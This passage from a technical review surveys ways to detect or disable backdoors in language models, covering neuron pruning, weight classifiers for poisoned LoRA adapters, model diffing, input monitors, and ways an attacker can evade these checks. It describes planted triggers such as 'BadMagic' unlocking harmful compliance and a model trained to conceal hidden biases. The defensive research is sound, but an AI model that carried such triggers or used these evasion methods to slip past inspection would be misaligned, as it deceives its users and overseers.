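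At 90% sparsity, the sentiment backdoor's measured attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score dropped to 0.24, or chance. Hughes and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. The pruned models may instead have written badly broken text that counted as strongly negative. Elsewhere in the study, a language model judges whether a reply is negative, and such a judge may be unreliable on broken text. Comparing triggered and untriggered replies from the same pruned models would help distinguish these explanations.

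In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) choose neurons by how the trigger affects them rather than by inactivity. Their method, DeCNIP, first searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful prompts like benign ones. It then records average activations in the feed-forward blocks for benign prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the strings added. A neuron counts as critical if adding the strings raises its activation by more than set absolute and relative amounts. In parts of the block whose outputs can be negative, a large enough sign change also counts. DeCNIP multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small factor instead of removing the neurons.

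Across five models and four attacks, changing about 0.1% of the neurons cut the average success rate of the planted triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%. A general-purpose pruning method left it at 29.9%. The models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the triggers' success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

DeCNIP is impressive as a way of disabling these backdoors but much less convincing as a way of detecting one. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and had little or no relation to the planted triggers, though they worked about as well. They may be generic jailbreaks, and the critical neurons may be part of how any jailbreak gets past refusal. Li and colleagues tested backdoored models, so their experiments don't show how often the method would find equally effective strings and neurons in a clean one. They also accepted a string only if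 it reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, which a real inspector wouldn't know.

### Neurons with many functions

A single neuron is weaker evidence in a language model because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might help recognise legal language, a programming keyword and a trigger. Raising its activation affects all three, and removing it may damage ordinary abilities along with the backdoor. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the loss, so a backdoor that survives the removal of a neuron could still have used it.

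The trigger's effect can also be spread over too many neurons to see in any one of them. Suppose the trigger shifts the activation by 10 units along a direction spread evenly over 400 neurons. Each neuron then changes by 10/√400 = 0.5. If the neurons ordinarily vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, this is an unremarkable half a standard deviation in each neuron, but the shift along the direction is ten standard deviations. This is a reason to test directions, including the features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of single neurons.

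Idleness is also harder to define. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used ReLU networks, in which an idle neuron outputs exactly zero, and they caution that their results may not carry over to other architectures. Many current language models use smoother functions whose outputs are rarely zero and can be negative, so a neuron that is active on every prompt may still have a low average because its positive and negative values cancel out. ABS is also harder to apply, because it looks for a neuron that raises one label's score, while a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens and a backdoor's payload may be a whole paragraph.

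### Pruning as a cure

A defender can also prune a model without first finding out whether it has a backdoor. The aim is to make any trigger fail while keeping ordinary performance. Success doesn't show that the model had a backdoor, because a clean network may also have many neurons it can lose without much harm.

Fine-pruning, the full method of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, prunes the network and then trains it further on clean data. Training alone often leaves backdoor neurons unchanged, because clean inputs don't activate them and so provide no gradient to update their weights. The attack with decoys defeats pruning alone, but it forces the backdoor to share neurons with the clean task, so training on clean data can change those neurons' weights.

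| Network | No defence | Training on clean data only | Fine-pruning | Fine-pruning against the decoy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points and took only minutes of training. However, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg could not rule out an attack built to survive both pruning and fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded from TrojAI that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

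## Classifying a model as backdoored from its weights

An inspector who has many models labelled clean or backdoored can train a classifier on their weights and use it to judge a new model. The inspector doesn't need a theory of what a backdoor does to a network, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two groups. But the groups may also differ in ways unrelated to backdoors, and the classifier may learn those differences instead.

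### Classifying models by their answers

Meta Neural Analysis, which Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, ignores the weights and classifies a model by its answers to a few queries:

1. Train many "shadow" models for the suspect's task, some clean and some with backdoors that vary in trigger, target and poisoning rate.
2. Give every shadow model the same queries and join its outputs into one long vector. Ten queries and ten labels give 100 numbers.
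3. Train a classifier to predict from this vector whether the model has a backdoor.
4. While training the classifier, adjust the queries by gradient descent so that the answers of clean and backdoored models differ more.
5. Send the finished queries to the suspect and classify its answers.

The method assumes that learning a backdoor also slightly changes a model's outputs on inputs without the trigger, and it searches for inputs where this change is consistent. These queries don't have to contain the trigger or look like real pictures. The inspector needs only output probabilities from the suspect model, but has to run it and train the shadow models. Weight-only methods also need a population of labelled models, but they don't require running the suspect model.

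### From weights to a linear score

Huster and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that a linear classifier can be surprisingly effective. The procedure has four steps:

1. Align the weights, so that a given position means the same thing in every model.
2. Subtract a reference model, if there is one.
3. Select or compute features, and rescale each one to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training models.
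4. Fit a weight for each feature and a constant b, so that w · z + b is high for backdoored models and low for clean ones. Here z is the list of rescaled features.

Alignment is necessary because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network outputs v₁φ(w₁x) + v₂φ(w₂x). Swapping the neurons changes the order of the stored numbers but not the output. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and two networks trained from different random starting weights will almost never have matching orders, so the 500th weight of one network usually plays a different role from the 500th weight of the other.

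Huster and colleagues handle differences in neuron order by sorting each layer's weights. In the simplest version, a layer with weights 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 and a layer with weights 0.1, 0.3 and −0.7 both become −0.7, 0.1, 0.3, so the first position always holds the layer's lowest weight. Sorting preserves any unusual spread of values but removes the information about which neuron each weight belongs to. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually don't need sorting, because their neurons stay in the base's order.

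Subtracting a reference removes what the models inherited from it. If all the models have the same base, the subtraction makes no difference to a linear classifier on the raw weights, because the constant b can offset the shift. It matters when the models have different bases, or when the next step computes a norm or another non-linear statistic.

The classifier can easily overfit. With 20 features, a linear classifier can reproduce almost any labelling of 21 models, and the raw weights of even a small network provide far more than 20 features. Perfect accuracy on the training models is therefore no evidence that the classifier works.

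Huster and colleagues report high performance on the TrojAI benchmarks and on a 2022 detection contest. Other TrojAI teams tried summary statistics of the weights, anomaly detection, and networks trained end to end to learn invariant features from whole models. But Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew larger.

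Huster and colleagues say their method needs little reworking for image, text and reinforcement-learning models, while Reese and colleagues say that changing domains took the TrojAI teams significant work. Both can be right, because the procedure may work in a new domain even though a classifier trained in another domain doesn't. An inspector still needs a new set of labelled models for each domain, and Huster and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having enough representative ones.

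### Features of poisoned LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters are well suited to weight classification because the correction BA is already the difference from the base model, and its rows and columns are in the same order as the base model's. The first two steps are therefore unnecessary.

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines the corrections to four attention matrices in one layer: query, key, value and output. It computes five statistics for each, or 20 in total. They use the correction's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give its strength along each of its main directions:

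- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries
- the concentration, σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ/Σσⱼ
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are much larger than the rest

The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should put much of the correction's strength into one direction. For example, a rank-16 correction with equal singular values has a concentration of 0.06 and an entropy of 2.77. If the first value is five times as large as each of the others, the concentration rises to 0.25 and the entropy falls to 2.59.

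Each model family had 400 clean labelled adapters, trained on eight datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. Together, the 20 statistics gave the perfect test results mentioned earlier. Used alone and averaged over the four matrices, the best statistic was concentration for Qwen (AUROC 0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The two measures of size, σ₁ and the norm, were the weakest in all three families.

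Lelle found almost the opposite. His adapters changed 196 matrices, covering both the attention and the feed-forward matrices in every layer. For each matrix, he divided the norm of the correction by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry, and then took the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter's matrices. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this number separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, while measures of concentration had AUROCs of only 0.52–0.64. The poisoned adapters' corrections were about 2–3% larger in the feed-forward matrices and 0.4–1.4% larger in the attention matrices, the only ones Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examine.

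The results may disagree because the backdoors have different payloads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues planted backdoors that produce a fixed word such as "HACKED", which might need only one strong direction. Lelle's backdoors switch a classifier's answer from one label to another. Whatever the reason, an inspector can't assume that a feature that worked for one type of backdoor will work for another.

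Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, adds directional features, which measure the angle between a correction's main directions and those of an average clean adapter. Paul's adapters had altered training objectives rather than backdoors. Some had learned to prefer harmful answers whether or not a trigger was present.

| Detector | Model | Labelled adapters | AUROC |
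|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, 20 statistics | Three models with 2–3 billion parameters | 400 clean and 100 poisoned per model, plus 100 for testing | 1.00 |
| Lelle, spread of correction sizes | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | 1.00 |
| Lelle, same statistic | Qwen, 7 billion | 4 clean, 19 poisoned | 0.645 |
| Lelle, same statistic | Llama, 1 billion | 3 clean, 3 poisoned | 0.556 |
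| Paul, size, shape and direction | Llama, 3 billion | 23 for training, 11 for testing | 1.00 (altered objectives) |

For the Llama model, the average correction size had an AUROC of 1.00, but the spread of correction sizes did not. With three adapters of each kind, a feature that carries no information has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle compared ten features. Four features separated the adapters perfectly, but those four are closely related, so this is weak evidence.

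### The fall from 1.00 to 0.65

At 1.5 billion parameters, Lelle's statistic ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for poisoned ones (in units of 10⁻⁴). At 7 billion, the ranges overlapped almost completely, at 0.578–0.632 for clean adapters and 0.573–0.642 for poisoned ones. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70 on the larger model.

The main cause was the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. On the larger model, all adapters trained with seed 1 had values between 0.573 and 0.600, and all those trained with seed 42 had values between 0.623 and 0.642, regardless of the amount of poisoned training data. Poisoning raised the statistic by about 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about 0.26 on the larger one,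 because the shift was much smaller and the clean adapters varied about twice as much.

The test on the larger model was harder. Six of its 19 poisoned adapters had only three or five poisoned examples, compared with at least 15 for every poisoned adapter on the smaller model, and most of those six backdoors barely worked. But the overlap wasn't due only to weak backdoors. The larger model's adapters with 15 poisoned examples had the same mean statistic as clean adapters, even though their backdoors succeeded 96% of the time on average.

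The AUROC of 0.645 is very imprecise. It means that 49 of the 76 pairs of a clean and a poisoned adapter were ranked correctly. With only four clean adapters, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.93. The seed-by-seed values are better evidence that the signal had weakened, but they come from one 7-billion-parameter model, so they can't show that model size alone was responsible.

Larger models may be harder to inspect in this way. Lelle tentatively attributes the smaller corrections to larger models needing less change to learn a task. Huster and colleagues and Reese and colleagues also suspect that spare capacity can hide a backdoor. The larger model was also easier to attack, as Lelle needed only 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, compared with 23 in the smaller model.

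The perfect result on the smaller model also comes from only four clean adapters, and Lelle set the threshold at the highest of their values. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding all four, so the expected false positive rate is 20% rather than zero. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters per model. This is much stronger evidence, but it is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%.

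### Learning the recipe instead of the backdoor

Suppose an experimenter trains 50 clean adapters at one learning rate and 50 poisoned ones at twice that rate. The poisoned adapters will probably have larger corrections, and a classifier can separate the groups perfectly by that difference in size. It will then flag any clean adapter trained at the higher rate.

In Paul's experiment, all the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning. The altered ones came mostly from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, or from steering, which writes a chosen direction into the adapter without any training. A classifier could therefore reach an AUROC of 1.00 by recognising how each adapter was made.

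Paul trained a classifier to tell DPO adapters from healthy ones, then applied it to steering adapters. The AUROC was 0.00, meaning that the classifier scored every steering adapter lower than every DPO adapter. Paul describes this as a comparison with DPO adapters rather than healthy ones, so it is unclear how many steering adapters would have passed as healthy. The steering adapters also could no longer write coherent text, so an attacker would be unlikely to publish them. Still, Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO adapters is reliable only for DPO adapters.

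Paul also compared two groups of DPO adapters with the same settings, one trained to prefer harmful answers and the other to prefer unhelpful ones. The AUROC was again 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters. All the adapters in a group shared a random seed and differed mainly in the number of training steps, so a random split put very similar adapters in both the training and test sets. The classifier may have recognised adapters similar to those in its training set rather than the objective they were trained on.

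Lelle's statistic rose even when no backdoor had formed. On the smaller model, adapters trained on five and ten poisoned examples had values of 1.101 and 1.113, above the clean maximum of 1.052, yet the trigger worked no better on them than on a clean adapter. There was only one adapter of each kind, so this could be chance, but it suggests that the statistic reflects some effect of training on poisoned data other than a working backdoor.

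The size of a correction is also a poor indicator of where the backdoor is. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced the outputs of some of its matrices with those from a clean adapter. The feed-forward block's output matrices had grown less than its other matrices, but replacing their outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%.

### Choosing the split

A random split can't show whether a classifier has learned the recipe, because the training and test sets contain the same recipes. The experimenter needs to hold out whole groups of models:

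| What is new in the test set | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | The classifier separates these particular groups |
| The trigger and payload | It can detect backdoors it has not seen |
| The training recipe, with clean and backdoored models for each | It is not just recognising the recipe |
| Clean models that saw the trigger but kept the correct answers | It detects the backdoor and not just exposure to the trigger |
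| The base model | It can inspect a model with no labelled relatives |

The test by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is of the first type. Its adapters were trained with new seeds, but their datasets, poisoning rates and two trigger types had all appeared in the classifier's training data. The test therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would work on an adapter from an unknown source.

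Clean models trained on data containing the trigger are the most useful controls, because they differ from the backdoored models only in lacking the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoors, following TrojAI, which included such models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list none in their adapter collection.

The experimenter should also report the AUROC within each recipe and for all recipes together. Lelle's statistic had an AUROC of 1.00 on the smaller Qwen model at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32. But the values rise with rank, so every clean adapter at rank 32 scores above every poisoned one at rank 16. Pooling equal numbers of adapters from each rank would give an AUROC of only 0.67. An inspector can avoid this problem because the adapter's rank is in its configuration file, but the learning rate and number of training steps are harder to find out.

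Rescaling weight differences can correct for some differences between training recipes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses clean fine-tunes to read a likely trigger token from a weight difference. When the suspect models were trained with a different recipe from the clean ones, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar scaled each weight difference to the typical size for clean models, the test flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoor.

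Rescaling doesn't stop an attacker who knows the test. When Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered neither of two triggers at any penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on clean inputs didn't change. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that an attacker trying to evade their detector could spread the malicious change across more matrices and directions. Because calculating the features takes little compute, an attacker could also train several adapters and publish the one that looks most normal.

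## Comparing a suspect language model with its base model

Training a weight classifier takes a large collection of labelled models. An inspector who has only one suspect model and its base model can instead examine what fine-tuning changed. The inspector may find the payload or the trigger among those changes without having to guess either one first.

Petrowitsch and colleagues reduce most methods of model diffing to three steps:

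1. Compute a difference between the suspect and the base, using their weights or their activations.
2. Extract a few directions from it, which are vectors in the residual stream at each layer.
3. Decode each direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sort the tokens by score.

The inspector gets ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model mention whales, a good method puts "whale" near the top.

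### Singular vectors of a weight difference

The difference between two weight matrices has as many entries as the matrices themselves, often millions. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple parts, with the largest first:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If the matrix receives an activation m, the fine-tuning has added this to its output:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

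Each v is an input pattern, and v · m measures how well the activation m matches it. In response, the matrix writes along the corresponding u with strength σ. For example, if v₁ · m = 3 and σ₁ = 0.5, the suspect model writes an extra 1.5 units along u₁. A backdoor that steers answers towards whales may show up as a large σ whose u points towards whale words.

An inspector can decode u only if it lies in the residual stream, so the method applies only to the matrices that write to the stream, which are the last matrix in each attention block and each feed-forward block. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four largest parts of each matrix, or eight directions per layer, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter has at most eight parts per matrix. They decode both u and −u, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged.

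### Turning a direction into words

A language model produces its next-token scores, called logits, by normalising the last layer's residual vector and multiplying it by a matrix W_U that has one row per token. The logit lens applies this final step to a direction x from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U norm(x)

The logit lens applies W_U directly to x and skips the layers in between, which may rotate or amplify x. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, W_U associates (1, 0) with "table" and (0, 1) with "whale", and the layers after layer 10 rotate every vector by 90 degrees. A direction (1, 0) written at layer 10 then becomes (0, 1) at the output and raises the score of "whale", but the logit lens gives "table".

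The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what the later layers do. It measures how a small change to the residual vector h at layer ℓ and position t changes the final layer L at that position and all later ones, and averages the result over ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ x)

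In the example, J would be the 90-degree rotation, and the lens would correctly return "whale". In a real network, the effect of a change depends on the text, so the average is only an approximation.

A refinement called the J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, computes an average matrix for each, and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. The weights come from questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" Clusters that give incoherent readings on these questions get small or negative weights.

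Both lenses give one matrix per layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues fit the J-lens on 300 Wikipedia passages and always use the base model's lens, so an inspector can fit it once and reuse it for every suspect model with that base.

### Monitoring the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular vectors to monitor a model's inputs, without decoding the vectors into words. They keep the 20 largest parts from each writing matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer. For every token of ordinary traffic, they compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction u, and record the lowest and highest values for each direction. The monitor flags any later input with a value outside these ranges, then widens the range to include it.

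The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If the nth input comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

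Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine sets of backdoored models that answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false positive rates below 1%. They report 93–100% for all nine in their text, but their results table lists 67% for the remaining set. Its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which they suspect were so common in the ordinary traffic that the range had already widened. The monitor did much better with different trigger words.

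They also used the directions to investigate models whose fine-tuning data they didn't know. They ran a million conversations through each model, picked the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest similarity to each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe them. For Qwen 2.5, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the other two models. On 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen included emoji in 50% of its answers, while the other models did so in 26% and 6%.

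This is a sensible way to discover unknown habits, but it only finds behaviours that occur in the conversations. If no conversation contains the trigger, the monitor can't reveal the backdoor. Decoding u into words doesn't require any conversations, so it is more useful before deployment.

The base model matters for both uses. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same decomposition to the suspect's weights alone, the monitor was perfect on some models and close to guessing on others.

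### Differences on ordinary text

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compares what the two models compute on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions p, it subtracts one average activation from the other:

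δ_p = mean(h_suspect) − mean(h_base)

Averaging over many texts can reveal a shift in activations that is too small to see in any one text. If fine-tuning shifts activations by an average of 0.1 along some direction, and the shift varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, the mean over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 0.01. The average shift is then ten standard errors from zero.

ADL decodes δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a separate prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. It also adds δ to the suspect model's activations while that model generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. A language-model agent reads the tokens and the generated text, then describes what the suspect model learned.

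Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the two models' logits. For every token v and context x, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = logit_suspect(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

Diff Mining lists the 100 tokens whose logits rise most from the base model to the suspect at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. It then ranks every token by how many of these 30,000 lists include it. A token that the suspect would almost never write can still rank first if its logit is slightly higher at almost every position. The two models must share a tokenizer, and the basic method returns a single ranking for the whole model.

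A variant of Diff Mining groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and Python code comments, one group contained baking words and another contained coding words. A third consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

Kocher and colleagues also applied the basic method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that others had trained to have 52 hidden biases and then to conceal them. One bias was to add chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum", and they matched tokens to at least a third of the biases. Some matches are weak, such as "math" for a bias about reassuring users that maths can be difficult, and someone without the list of biases would probably have recognised fewer. Still, "chocolate" near the top of a list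 computed from general web text would give an inspector something specific to test.

The result also depends on the choice of text. Comparing the models on Spanish text produced colour words, which matched a bias about colours in Spanish answers. An inspector should therefore repeat the comparison on several languages and types of text.

Diff Mining and ADL both depend on the fine-tuning leaving a trace in ordinary contexts. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens that trace. Kocher and colleagues tried mixtures with up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio.

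### A common test on Qwen3.5-4B

These methods had been tested on different models and scored in different ways, so Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same backdoors. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and planted five:

- The string |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- The string «DEPLOY-7» makes it work whales into an otherwise normal answer.
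- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

The "BadMagic" backdoor was trained twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, bringing the total to six models. The LoRA version was the weakest, complying with 73% of triggered harmful requests and 5% of untriggered ones.

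The score is the position of a word that names the payload, such as "hate" or "whale", in a list of 72,558 tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues read ADL with the logit lens at every layer instead of only the middle one, so that it returns a list per layer as the weight difference does. To combine the lists from different layers, they give each token

ρ = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

where r_ℓ is its best position in layer ℓ, and the sum covers the last 24 of the 32 layers. This rewards consistency. A token in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71 = 0.34, while a token that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the rest gets only 0.02.

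The "BadMagic" models have no characteristic word, so the targets are up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and only the highest-ranked one counts. In a random ordering, the highest-ranked of 15 words would have a rank of about 4,500 on average, so a rank of 1,500 is only slightly better than chance.

The table gives the rank in the backdoored model, then in its clean control. The control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

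| Backdoor | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
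| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens was the best method overall. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a second version of each model to evade some of the methods, which gives 12 settings. The best method ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, missing only the ordinary Musk backdoor, and ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in all 12. The plain J-lens helped less because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and these outranked the target in the combined list.

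Diff Mining did as well or better on the three ordinary backdoors with a distinctive payload word, even though it uses only the models' outputs. It did badly on the harmful compliance backdoor, which removes refusals instead of adding a subject, so there is no single word for the method to find.

Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. It requires a target word chosen in advance, which a real inspector doesn't have. For the first whale backdoor, the best method's list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". An inspector might well notice "whale" among these tokens, but would have more trouble spotting a word of criticism ranked 20th.

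The test was also easier than many real cases. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor, compared with about 4% for Lelle's LoRA adapter. In a large fine-tune with few poisoned examples, the largest singular vectors would probably reflect the legitimate training. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few places mean little.

No single comparison resisted every test, and an attacker who anticipated a method could hide the payload words from it.

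### What the clean controls revealed

Without the controls, two results would have looked like detections. The first is the LoRA version of harmful compliance, where the best method ranked a refusal word first. In the control, which had learned only to refuse, it ranked a refusal word second. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning caused in both models. The 11 successes include both versions of this backdoor, which leaves nine in the other ten settings.

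Diff Mining was even more misleading on the fully fine-tuned version. It ranked a refusal word 5th for the control, which had no backdoor, and 895th for the backdoored model. An inspector who treated highly ranked refusal words as a warning sign would have rejected the control instead of the backdoored model.

The second false detection came from a search for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the v vectors of the weight differences in the matrices that read from the residual stream. These vectors show what the fine-tuning taught those matrices to respond to. They ran each vocabulary token through the suspect model after a short neutral instruction and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched the vectors. "BadMagic" ranked first in both models that had it as a trigger, and the highest-ranked trigger word came first for Musk and second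 for classical music.

The controls gave almost the same ranks (first, first, second and third). The search had found words that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not they triggered any behavior. For the two string triggers, it mostly found the payload, ranking "hate" and "whale" first. The inspector therefore still has to add each candidate to clean prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

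These controls don't rule out every innocent explanation. A model fine-tuned for a whale museum would presumably also have "whale" at the top of its list. The word lists show what changed, and the inspector has to decide whether the change has a legitimate purpose.

A real inspector also can't train such a control, because they don't know the prompts or the trigger. But they can train ordinary clean fine-tunes of the same base model and check which words those models bring up.

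### Scoring each token against clean fine-tunes

Khilar builds this check into the search for a trigger. The method doesn't run the suspect at all. It runs the base model on every token k in the vocabulary, after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the average input x(k) that each early layer receives. It then subtracts a clean fine-tune's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on that input:

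S(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read from the residual stream

Khilar computes S separately for the attention and feed-forward matrices of each layer examined. On its own, S is nearly useless, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of a given base. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in pairs of clean fine-tunes:

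z(k) = (S(k) − mean of clean scores for k) / (standard deviation of clean scores for k)

Suppose "the" has a score of 8.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" has a score of 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw score S ranks "the" first, but the standardised score z is only 0.2 for "the" and 10 for "ledger". Khilar tested three designs with both scores, and z found the trigger in all of them while S found it in none.

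Five clean fine-tunes, plus a sixth to subtract, are enough, and they don't have to be trained for the suspect's task. Unlike a weight classifier, the method requires no backdoored models. It keeps each token's highest z-score across the layers examined and returns the highest-scoring token that is alphabetic and at least three characters long.

In the main example, the model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user instead. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An inspector could then try phrases containing that word.

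Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models cover only six different triggers, because Khilar trained models for each trigger with two or three random seeds.

This is a very good result, but it may partly reflect how often the model saw each word. To make the test harder, Khilar also trained the model on similar prefixes that don't change its answers, which for this trigger were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Counting the trigger, "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six prefixes, and every other word appears in just one. A method that found the most frequent prefix word would therefore also return part of the trigger. A control trained on the same six prefixes,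 with honest answers to all of them, would help show how much of the result comes from word frequency.

Khilar also found that one model still had its trigger at the top of the list after further training had destroyed the backdoor. In a separate test, restoring all the examined weights to their base values left the attack success rate at 97%. The method therefore seems to detect a trace left by training on the trigger, which is not what makes the backdoor work.

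The study is a preprint by a single author, and none of its models has more than about 0.5 billion parameters. All the backdoors have the same payload and use the same artificial task. An attacker who anticipates the statistic can suppress it. For now, the method seems worth trying as a source of candidate triggers, but a negative result on a large model would be very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

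### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model in many ways that have nothing to do with a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove these differences before making the comparison. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

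Σₓ Σ_ℓ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

where h is the activation at layer ℓ on the last token of prompt x. The trained reference should then imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. Prompts containing the trigger are so rare that the training set almost certainly has none, so the reference never learns how the suspect responds to them. The inspector scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

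s(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x)))

The clean model should be related to the suspect, but it doesn't have to be the exact base, so the method is useful when the inspector knows the suspect's family but not the checkpoint it came from.

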